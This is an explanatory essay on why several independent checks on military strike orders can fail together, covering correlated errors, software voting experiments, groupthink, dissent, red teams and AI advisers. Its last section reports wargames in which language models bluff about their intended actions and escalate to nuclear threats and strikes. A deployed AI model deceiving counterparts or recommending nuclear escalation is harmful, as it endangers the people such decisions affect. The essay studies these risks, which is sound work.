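Officers can fail to be independent even if they never influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that anything that affects several people's judgements can make them wrong together. Conversation is only one cause of shared error, and each cause needs a different remedy.

If the general says "those are clearly launchers" before the other two have looked, their consent may just repeat hers. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) observes that when most of a group blindly follows one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. Having each officer write down a judgement before anyone speaks would prevent this.

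But conversation can also correct mistakes, as it did on B-59, where Arkhipov pointed out a signal that Savitsky had missed. Suppose that conferring halves each officer's error rate from 0.3 to 0.15 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5. If one objection is enough to halt an order, about 6 per cent of mistaken orders pass, compared with 2.7 per cent when the officers don't confer. If two objections are needed, conferring lowers the figure from 21.6 per cent to about 13.5 per cent. Whether officers should confer before deciding therefore depends partly on how many objections it takes to halt an order.

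Keeping the officers in separate rooms does not protect against a misleading briefing that all three have read. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that people in courtrooms and on many expert panels normally share the same evidence. Jurors see the evidence, not the crime itself, so the facts can affect their votes only through that evidence. At the depot, all three officers see the same drone footage and the same 87 per cent figure. If 10 per cent of mistaken orders come with a package that would convince any careful reader, adding more careful readers cannot bring the share of mistaken orders that pass below 10 per cent. Another source of evidence, such as a second drone or the analyst's old note about tankers, might reduce that share.

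New information won't help much if the officers all interpret it the same way. Three graduates of one targeting course may have learned that a long vehicle with a cylindrical load and an armed escort is a launcher. They could watch three different drone feeds and all mistake a guarded water convoy for launchers, while an officer with years of logistics experience might recognize the convoy.

Some cases would fool people with different sources and training. The enemy may have built decoys for that purpose, or the light may be too poor for anyone to tell a tank from a missile tube. Conditions around the officers can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives heat and noise as examples, and both were severe aboard B-59. Adding more officers helps little in these cases, but waiting until morning might help.

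The beta-binomial calculation fits a shared briefing, shared training or a hard case fairly well, because each of these affects x and the officers decide separately once x is fixed. It fits conversation between officers less well, because one officer's decision then directly changes another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that opinions are independent once everything that influences more than one of them is held constant, provided that no opinion influences another.

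### How many votes is a panel worth?

The effective number of independent votes in a group is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors.

A panel's effective number is the size of an independent panel whose average vote would vary by chance as much as the actual panel's does. If one vote has variance s², the average of n independent votes has variance s² / n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r.

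Three officers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent officers. Adding more officers with the same correlation, r, can never raise this number above 1 / r, which is 2 in this case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the same formula to estimate that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

The formula treats every pair of judges as about equally correlated. If two of the three officers trained together and the third came from a different service, the average correlation does not show that the outsider's objection is worth more than either of the others'. The formula also applies to the average of the votes, but a halting rule does not average them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict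 how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that majority decisions can become less reliable even as the measured correlation falls, if the shared errors are concentrated in a small group of judges.

The effective-number formula doesn't predict how well a veto works either. Seven officers with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.75, yet if each has a veto, they let through 8.4 per cent of mistaken orders, slightly fewer than the 9 per cent that two independent officers let through. The formula can show that a panel is weaker than it looks, but a halting rule needs the full calculation.

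### What correlated votes do to Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for consulting many people dates to 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If voters are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and that likelihood approaches certainty.

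The reasoning resembles tossing a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Three tosses may well give two tails, but in ten thousand the share of heads will be very close to 70 per cent, and so almost certainly above half. With three officers, the two-objection rule is a majority vote. If each officer independently recognises 70 per cent of mistaken orders, a majority vote among three will stop 78.4 per cent of them, compared with about 84 per cent among five and about 92 per cent among eleven.

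With correlated votes, most of this improvement disappears. In the beta-binomial example, three officers stop 71.4 per cent of mistaken orders by majority vote, and an unlimited number would stop only about 73 per cent. More than half of all officers would approve the remaining 27 per cent, so asking more officers makes a majority for approving those orders more likely.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem of this kind. They divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is right with some probability p above one half, and hard ones, on which each is right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of easy problems. If most problems are easy, the group is still right more often than an individual, but it never becomes infallible.

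Even that improvement depends on the symmetry between p and 1 − p. Suppose that 60 per cent of problems are easy, and that each officer gets 90 per cent of the easy problems right but only 45 per cent of the hard ones. A single officer is then right 72 per cent of the time. A majority vote in a very large group is right on nearly all of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, so accuracy falls to about 60 per cent.

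Condorcet's theorem assumes that officers err independently and are right more often than not. Applying it separately to each set of circumstances, such as all dusk sightings with a misleading intercept, makes the first assumption more plausible. The shared causes within a set are the same for everybody, so the officers' remaining errors may well be independent. But the second assumption becomes less plausible, because in some sets most officers will be wrong. Both effects grow as the analysis holds more shared causes fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

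A single veto avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need a majority. Suppose an order contains a mistake that is hard to spot, and each of eleven officers, deciding separately, has only a one in five chance of noticing it. A majority will object about 1 per cent of the time, but at least one officer will object about 91 per cent of the time. The drawback is that a single veto can also halt justified orders. If each officer wrongly objects to a tenth of those orders, again independently, the eleven will together halt about 69 per cent of them.

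### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Experiments can test whether people who work apart make independent mistakes, and the best-known one comes from software engineering. In the 1970s engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. The method relies on the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

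*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of 27 programs written from the same specification, nine by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked them against fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

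The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email, so that nobody would pick up hints from a conversation. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program they had already tested very heavily. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

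Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them too. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure. Their error correlation is about 0.59, a little above the figure in the three-officer example. But this pair is unusually bad, and many other pairs never failed together.

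The mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them clean up. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

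About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that ordinary testing removes the faults peculiar to one programmer and leaves the common ones. Military vetting could do the same. Once an order has passed an analyst, a planner and a lawyer, the mistakes they would notice are gone, and the general is more likely to miss any that remain too.

The experiment covered one small task, and most of its programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result extended to other programs. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but they did not conclude that the method is useless. Some of its supporters attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*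 of inaccurate statements about what they had done.

The experiment with student programmers applies to military officers only by analogy. But the students had no contact, came from two universities and had every reason to get the answer right, and their programs still failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The fact that three officers work separately is therefore weak evidence that they will catch each other's mistakes.

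Measuring the correlation between objectors' errors directly may be impossible where it matters most. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to count. Mistaken nuclear orders are much rarer than failed software tests, so they provide even less data.

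Knight and Leveson also describe a railway in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that avoided voting. Two separately written programs controlled the signals, and if the programs disagreed, the lights turned red. This one-objection rule suits railways because a stopped train is usually safe. Halting an order to bomb the depot is also fairly safe if the border has been quiet beyond twenty kilometres for two weeks. But during a real missile attack, stopping may be as dangerous as going ahead.

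### Can an extra check make everyone less careful?

So far we have assumed that each officer is equally careful no matter how many others there are. Sagan questioned a similar assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons.

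Common-mode error occurs when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. The designer Don Norman illustrates it in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) with the hydraulic lines of the DC-10 airliner, which ran close enough together for one accident to cut them all. The common cause could also be a traitor in a guard force or a misleading briefing given to officers.

Sagan's other reasons concern how people behave when they know others are also checking. Social shirking means each person does less because they assume others will do the work. A lawyer who knows two more officers must approve the depot strike may read the package less closely. Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because the safeguards seem strong. A general might send up a doubtful target she would otherwise have rejected, trusting the lawyer to stop it if necessary.

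Carelessness would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of independent vetoes. If one careful officer misses 30 per cent of mistaken orders, three independent officers would each have to miss 67 per cent to let as many through. If the officers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, each would have to miss only 49 per cent. Shirking can also raise the correlation, since officers who all skip the same tedious check will all miss what it would have revealed.

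Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, accepted that guards affect each other but objected that nobody had public data on how much. The best number of guards depends almost entirely on the size of this effect. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn changed only the form of the loss, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The force then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly. With a loss of 5 per cent for each new guard, effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there well beyond fifteen guards.

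Bunn also pointed out that people can be braver in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they expected to lose, but they might stay and fight as part of a larger force. Similarly, an officer who thinks a lone objection will only damage her career may speak up if she expects another to join her, particularly under a two-objection rule. A larger guard force can also put two people on every critical task, so that one traitor can't cause a disaster alone.

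Other responses to Sagan were mixed. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred an approach based on risk assessment. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is among real guards or officers.

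Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already undergo, comparing guard forces of different sizes. An army could run a similar test by putting mistaken strike packages into exercises and recording which officers object when they believe they are the only check, and which object when they know that two others will look. The records would also show how often officers miss the same mistakes. Bunn noted that guards know when a test is under way and that people are less likely to shirk when they know they are being watched, a weakness that would apply to the army's exercises too.

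## Dissent among human advisers

An officer who notices a mistake still has to tell someone who can stop the order. In the depot case, the analyst's doubt about water tankers has to go through her section chief, a planner and a lawyer before it reaches the general. Any of them could drop it while doing their job conscientiously. If all three have their own doubts but keep quiet, the general will think that three people have checked the target and found nothing wrong.

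### How doubts go unheard

People are less likely to accept a correct answer from someone of low rank. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment with American bomber crews in the 1950s. When the pilot knew the correct answer to a problem, 94 per cent of the group accepted it, compared with 80 per cent when the navigator knew it and 63 per cent when the gunner did. An analyst's hunch about a blurry vehicle is harder to prove than the answer to a set problem, so her rank may matter even more.

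A leader can also discourage objections by stating a preference first. *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* (Fabre, 2022) tested 17 student pilots, all close to qualifying, on 50 scenarios in which they had to continue or abandon a landing. The students decided first alone, then alongside a professional airline captain, who met them in uniform and was scripted to choose landing in all but the most extreme scenarios. The students became more willing to take risks when deciding with the captain. The sample is small, but the set-up resembles a headquarters in one important way, because the junior person had already shown that they could judge the case without help.

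Some people keep quiet because they fear for their careers. In 1965 Vice-President Hubert Humphrey opposed escalating the war in Vietnam, and President Lyndon Johnson shut him out of the meetings about it. Others in the administration could see that objecting might get them excluded too. Expertise offers only limited protection. Nextgov reports that groups valued experts' comments more highly, but that expertise did not soften the negative effect of challenging the group often.

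Others assume somebody better placed will speak. The lawyer may think the planner would have mentioned any problem with the vehicles, while the planner thinks the section chief must have settled it. This resembles the social shirking that Sagan described among guards, except that here the officers have noticed the problem. Each silence also makes the next person less sure of their own doubt. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity. A single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to disagree.

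### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how capable advisers reach bad decisions in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. He thought this was most likely when the group was under stress, had little contact with outsiders and had a leader who made his preference plain. Members then censor themselves, take silence for agreement, put pressure on doubters and shield the leader from unwelcome information.

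One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had written to him opposing the plan but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had taken Schlesinger aside and told him not to push further because the president had made up his mind.

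Janis started with well-known disasters, found the symptoms of groupthink in each, and contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. But anyone who knows that a plan failed will notice silences that would seem harmless if it had worked. Luck also affects outcomes, so a plan's success or failure doesn't reliably show how carefully the group made its decision.

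Later historical evidence is less favourable to Janis's account. In 1998 the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that Janis had not been able to see. He argued that Kennedy and Johnson had thought hard about how backing down would hurt them politically at home, which is a different failing from wanting the group to agree. Kennedy had also received misleading advice about the invasion's chances. A franker discussion might not have exposed the problem, because everyone involved had received the same advice.

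Laboratory tests have given the theory mixed support. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologist Matie Flowers varied whether team members knew each other and whether the leader stated a view early or invited everyone else's first. Teams with an open leader proposed more solutions and brought out more facts, but it made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers. The experiment supports Janis's advice that a leader should hold back at first, but it counts against his claim that cohesion is the main cause of groupthink.

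"Groupthink" poorly explains any particular war, because its symptoms are easy to find after a failure and research has not supported its proposed central cause well. There is better evidence for self-censorship and deference to a leader, which can both occur even if the theory is wrong.

### What multiple advocacy requires

In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy he called multiple advocacy. The president arranges for officials who favour competing options to argue for them in front of him, rather than hoping that a doubter will speak up. The system uses existing disagreements, since the State Department and the Pentagon often want different things.

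George set three conditions. The advocates need roughly comparable information, staff, influence and skill in argument. If the Pentagon sends forty analysts and the State Department sends one deputy, the debate will only make the Pentagon's option look well tested. The president has to take part and enforce the rules, and there has to be enough time for a real exchange.

George wanted an official, normally the national security adviser, to act as a custodian of the process. The custodian would notice when an option had no competent advocate and find one for it. He worried about custodians who also pushed their own policies, because they could then decide which rivals the president heard.

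The political scientist I. M. Destler replied that the system had drawbacks. Officials who argued publicly for an option may resent losing and carry out the decision half-heartedly, and a president may need a few trusted advisers more than he needs a balanced debate. Adding advocates also raises the risk of leaks, because more people know the plan.

Four minutes is far too little time for multiple advocacy about the vehicles at the depot. An army could still use it earlier, when deciding whether strikes beyond twenty kilometres should need someone else's agreement. The general would then have a rule that people had already debated properly.

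### Can someone be told to disagree?

If nobody objects, a leader can assign a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against the proposal whatever they believe. The Catholic Church created such a post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The role is attractive to a military staff because nobody can accuse the objector of disloyalty for following orders.

Nemeth doubted for years that it worked. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), in Spirituality & Health, describes in the first person the two experiments that tested it. In the first, begun in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed an injury lawsuit by computer. They had to choose an award for pain and suffering from eight bands, the highest of which was more than $525,000. Everyone chose less than $150,000, in line with pretests showing that everyone would favour a low award.

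The messages each participant read were in fact scripted. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had told B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases of disagreement, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about B.

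Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides and produced more thoughts of their own instead of paraphrasing the others. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, and seem to have used the exercise to reassure themselves.

One possible explanation was that the participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with what she had to argue, and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same comments in every version. Participants then proposed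 as many solutions as they could.

People who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate did better than the others, which surprised almost everyone who had tried to predict it. Even when people knew that the advocate believed her position, the benefit was lost once the experimenter had asked her to play the role. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, partly because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

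During the Vietnam War, Under Secretary of State George Ball sincerely opposed escalation and wrote long memoranda against it. According to Ball, President Johnson decided to call him the "devil's advocate" so that outsiders who heard of his objections would not think the administration was divided. If Nemeth's result carries over, the label would have made Ball's colleagues take his arguments less seriously. Nobody can tell how much it mattered, since Johnson had many other reasons for going to war.

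Both of Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas participants came up with, not whether a group made the right decision. The participants also typed to strangers about matters in which they had no stake. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, came closer to real decision-making. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and studied whether they looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Groups whose members really disagreed were less prone to this than groups that used a devil's advocate.

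Sincere dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In another experiment, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. Each member held different information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups that began by disagreeing did significantly better, even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. At the depot, someone who mistakes the vehicles for fuel lorries might prompt the drone pass that shows they carry water.

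Devil's advocates can still help. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined groups that allocated money between two alternatives over several rounds. "Escalation of commitment" means persisting with a losing course or putting more into it, which is one way that wars grow. Groups showed less of this tendency when they contained real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. The role may give people who already disagree a structure for doing so, a benefit that a unanimous group can't get.

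A commander who wants dissent should look for an officer who already has doubts before assigning someone to invent objections. This is hard because officers with doubts have often learned to keep quiet.

### Kennedy's committee in October 1962

Janis's favourite example of good procedure was the group, later called the ExComm, that advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy first gathered his advisers on 16 October, and by the end of that morning's meeting he was saying that the United States would certainly destroy the missiles. If the advisers had simply followed him, there would have been an air strike.

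Several of the advisers objected during the following days. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed a naval blockade on the first evening, as a course between diplomacy and bombing. Ball argued that a surprise attack would be like Pearl Harbor and would leave Khrushchev no way out. Robert Kennedy made the same comparison, though on the first day he had also wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify an invasion. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, also preferred a blockade. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to the president urging him to try negotiation before force.

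A strike had strong advocates, including the Joint Chiefs, the CIA director John McCone and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. The president stayed away from some discussions, and according to Robert Kennedy people spoke more freely without him. The advisers split into groups that wrote the case for each option and criticised each other's papers. On 20 October the president chose the blockade. The next day the general who would have directed the air strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile, which confirmed his choice.

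The advisers had given Kennedy a workable alternative and better reasons to doubt the strike. A blockade also left the strike available for later, so Kennedy could choose the blockade without the hawks having to concede that they were wrong. Anyone who objects to an escalatory order can learn from this, because a commander may find it easier to accept a slower option than a refusal.

The case is nevertheless weak evidence that good procedure prevents war. It is a single crisis, and many things besides the way meetings ran had changed since the Bay of Pigs, including Kennedy's trust in confident military forecasts, which he had learned to doubt. The peaceful ending also depended on Khrushchev, who could have refused to withdraw the missiles however well the Americans deliberated. Choosing the blockade did not remove the danger either, because American ships hunted B-59 while enforcing it.

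Debate also did not correct the advisers' mistakes about important facts. They did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which those forces might have used against an invasion.

Kennedy also bypassed the committee at the most dangerous moment of the crisis. On 27 October Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Most of the ExComm opposed a trade, but the president kept returning to the idea. That evening he met a smaller group, which agreed that Robert Kennedy should privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be removed. The other members didn't know about the assurance. If it helped end the crisis, part of the credit belongs to the president, who resisted most of his advisers and hid the result from them.

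Time also helped the objectors. The administration kept its discovery secret for six days, and Kennedy said in a television interview that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had needed to act within the first 24 hours. If the ExComm had been working from a target list that allowed ten minutes for each decision, it would have had to decide while most of its members, including the president, still favoured bombing.

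### What 2,685 meetings show about advisers

One crisis can't show whether advisers usually matter. Presidents might listen and then do what they already intended, or appoint only people who agree with them. To test this, a team of political scientists collected the records of 2,685 meetings at which American presidents discussed foreign policy with their advisers between 1947 and 1988. The records cover 791 formal meetings of the National Security Council and 1,894 informal ones, with 1,134 different speakers.

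To estimate how hawkish each speaker was, meaning how far they believed in using force, the researchers used Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions about matters such as containing communism by force. They modeled how the answers varied with age, sex, education, party, and military or diplomatic experience, then applied the model to the same biographical facts about each speaker, adjusting for the way the two parties had swapped positions over the period. They could not infer hawkishness from what speakers recommended in the meetings, because those recommendations were what they wanted to explain.

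These estimates are rough, since two officers with similar careers can disagree completely about a war. But they did predict behaviour, with people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than people at the 20th.

In a sample of 258 presidential meetings, 64 per cent included some debate, and advisers dissented in 15 per cent of their remarks. About one in three of the presidents' remarks asked for information or advice. The meetings were much less deferential than Janis described, though these figures exclude doubts that people kept to themselves.

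Across all the meetings, presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. Meetings in which hawkish advisers did more of the talking produced more conflictual decisions. The expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish set of advisers as with the most dovish, when each adviser was weighted by their share of the remarks. The president's own estimated hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions, but the data cover only eight presidents, so this is weak evidence that presidents' views don't matter.

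Hawkish advisers might have spoken more when the president was already leaning towards force, so the researchers allowed for the topic of each meeting, recent threats and the differences between administrations. They also ran a separate analysis that ignored the meetings and compared the average hawkishness of senior advisers with the number of military disputes the country entered each month. The relationship remained in both analyses. Hawkishness varied far more within administrations than between them, so presidents did not choose only like-minded advisers.

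This evidence is observational, because nobody assigned advisers to presidents at random. It is good evidence that the choice of advisers affects what a government does, but much weaker evidence about dissent, because the study did not trace which individual objections stopped an action. It also gives no reason to expect that more advice leads to more restraint, since a hawk who objects to a diplomatic offer is also dissenting.

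### Red teams after the invasion of Iraq

In this section, a red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. The term can also mean a team that plays the enemy in a war game or attacks a computer network. Unlike a devil's advocate, members of a red team usually have time to investigate and may come to believe what they report.

American commanders adopted red teaming after they failed to foresee the insurgency and sectarian violence that followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recounts that the Army founded a school at Fort Leavenworth in 2004 to teach planners to recognise their biases and question assumptions. Within ten years, many of the major commands had adopted similar methods. By the time joint doctrine recommended red teams for independent review, support for them was already fading.

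*Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that the Army withdrew the school's funding in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other things. In September 2024, a search of the Army's personnel system, including the reserves and the National Guard, found 235 positions for trained red-team members. Red teaming is mentioned ten times in the Army's main planning manual, which is more than 400 pages long, and 61 times in the Marine Corps equivalent. Gerber writes that many commands kept the teams that imitate the enemy but closed those that examined the command's own reasoning.

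Gerber, who served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, says the team disputed the command's planning assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. Planners accepted that the alternatives were possible, but they had no clear way to write contingency plans for them without an explicit order, and nothing required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers.

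The red team was right on both points. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. But a former member chose these two examples, and red teams presumably also raised many doubts that proved unfounded. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, notes some evidence for their value in war games and mock trials but little general evidence that they improve group decisions. Oren's claim that red teams could have prevented the Army's misjudgements in Iraq cannot be tested.

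A red team can also push a government towards confrontation. In 1976 the CIA invited a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The panel concluded that the agency had been too complacent, but historians have since judged many of the panel's own estimates to be exaggerated. Whoever chooses a red team's members therefore has a lot of influence over which assumptions it attacks.

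Planners understandably resisted red teams because they were short of time and feared that constant criticism would spoil cooperation. Gerber answers that a bad assumption does much less harm when it is found in a briefing room than on the battlefield. That is convincing for a war plan that will go unused for two years, but less so for a target that may drive away in ten minutes. In either case, a red team holds no veto point unless somebody's approval depends on answering its objections.

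### Would a shared AI adviser strengthen groupthink?

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment convened technology and regional experts to work through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which AI advised American officials. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) drew on the exercise in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* to give reasons why AI could improve or harm group decisions. These arguments are informed conjecture, since nobody measured whether groups with an AI adviser decided better or worse.

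A program could help by suggesting options nobody had raised, criticising the favourite plan and checking that the group had considered the main alternatives. It also has no career to protect, and a junior analyst who would never contradict a general might be willing to voice doubts that the program's output supported. If Nemeth is right about role-playing, though, officials may dismiss a program's objections once they know someone instructed it to object.

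The pessimistic argument begins with overconfidence in the AI. If advisers all believe the system knows more than they do, they may converge on its answer, and experienced people with unusual ideas may stay silent. One expert at the workshop compared the system's presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A recommendation that everyone reads before the meeting could influence them as a leader does by speaking first, and if it is wrong, they could all make the same mistake.

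The participants themselves did not behave this way. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the human experts present. But specialists at a workshop may well be more suspicious than officials exhausted by days of crisis.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how a human majority and an AI influenced individuals' moral decisions. When the AI gave only its answers, participants mostly kept to their own opinions and saw it as an under-trained "soulless machine". When it also gave reasons, they conformed about as often as they did to the human majority, and described it as unbiased and rational. The Carnegie workshop's experts wanted explanations so that they could judge the advice, but those explanations might also make people more likely to give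 in to it.

Consulting several AI systems could help up to a point. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an online experiment with 348 participants, found that people made more accurate decisions with advice from a small panel of AIs than from one, but that larger panels did not help further. Neither experiment involved a committee led by a commander, so any effect on groupthink is a guess.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect the richest departments to build the best systems, which in Washington probably means the Pentagon. This would undermine George's first condition, that advocates have comparable resources. A diplomat arguing for delay would face both the Pentagon's staff and an AI system that the Pentagon had designed, trained and supplied with data. The archival study suggests this could matter, because it found that decisions tended to follow the advisers who talked the most. However,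 its records end in 1988 and cover only human advisers.

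## Whether language models object to escalation or recommend it

Most of the evidence on whether an AI system at a crisis meeting would argue for force or warn against it comes from simulations in which language models play the leaders of rival states. In these simulations, a model "chooses" an action by producing text that names one from a list, and the word does not imply that the model has preferences.

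### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

The two fictional states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other has a much larger army. Each game starts from one of seven scenarios, such as a dispute that allies are watching as a test of resolve, a race to control rare minerals, or a report that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack.

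On every turn, the model assesses the situation, including how far it can trust the opponent's statements, then predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and separately chooses its actual one, so it can bluff. Both sides move at the same time, then see each other's actions.

The actions form an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne scored its 30 rungs from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Eight rungs are concessions. The nuclear rungs begin at 125, where a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. The first nuclear strike, with a tactical (battlefield) weapon against a military target, is at 450.

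Under the game's rules, the state that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two states' actions, and a large enough lead wins outright. A threat to destroy cities gains much less territory until one of the states has used a nuclear weapon, which gives both an incentive to use one. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raises them one to three rungs on the escalation ladder. Only the state that had the accident learns that the escalation was accidental.

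### Threats, strikes and accidents

In every game, at least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons, and in 95 per cent of games both sides did. The table shows how far each model escalated. Each percentage is out of 14 appearances, because a model's game against itself counts twice, so 7 per cent is one appearance.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
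|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above (nuclear signalling) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above (labelled "tactical use") | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above (threat of strategic attack) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| 1000, by choice | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The "tactical use" row probably mixes threats with strikes. Payne ranked two threats (850 and 950) above the strikes (450, 575 and 725), so a model could pass 450 by threatening cities without firing anything. He reports tactical use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. He also counts three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those came in three separate games and no strike followed, somebody still used a nuclear weapon in 17 of the 21. Some of those strikes may have been accidental, since an accident could turn a threat at 350 into a strike at 450.

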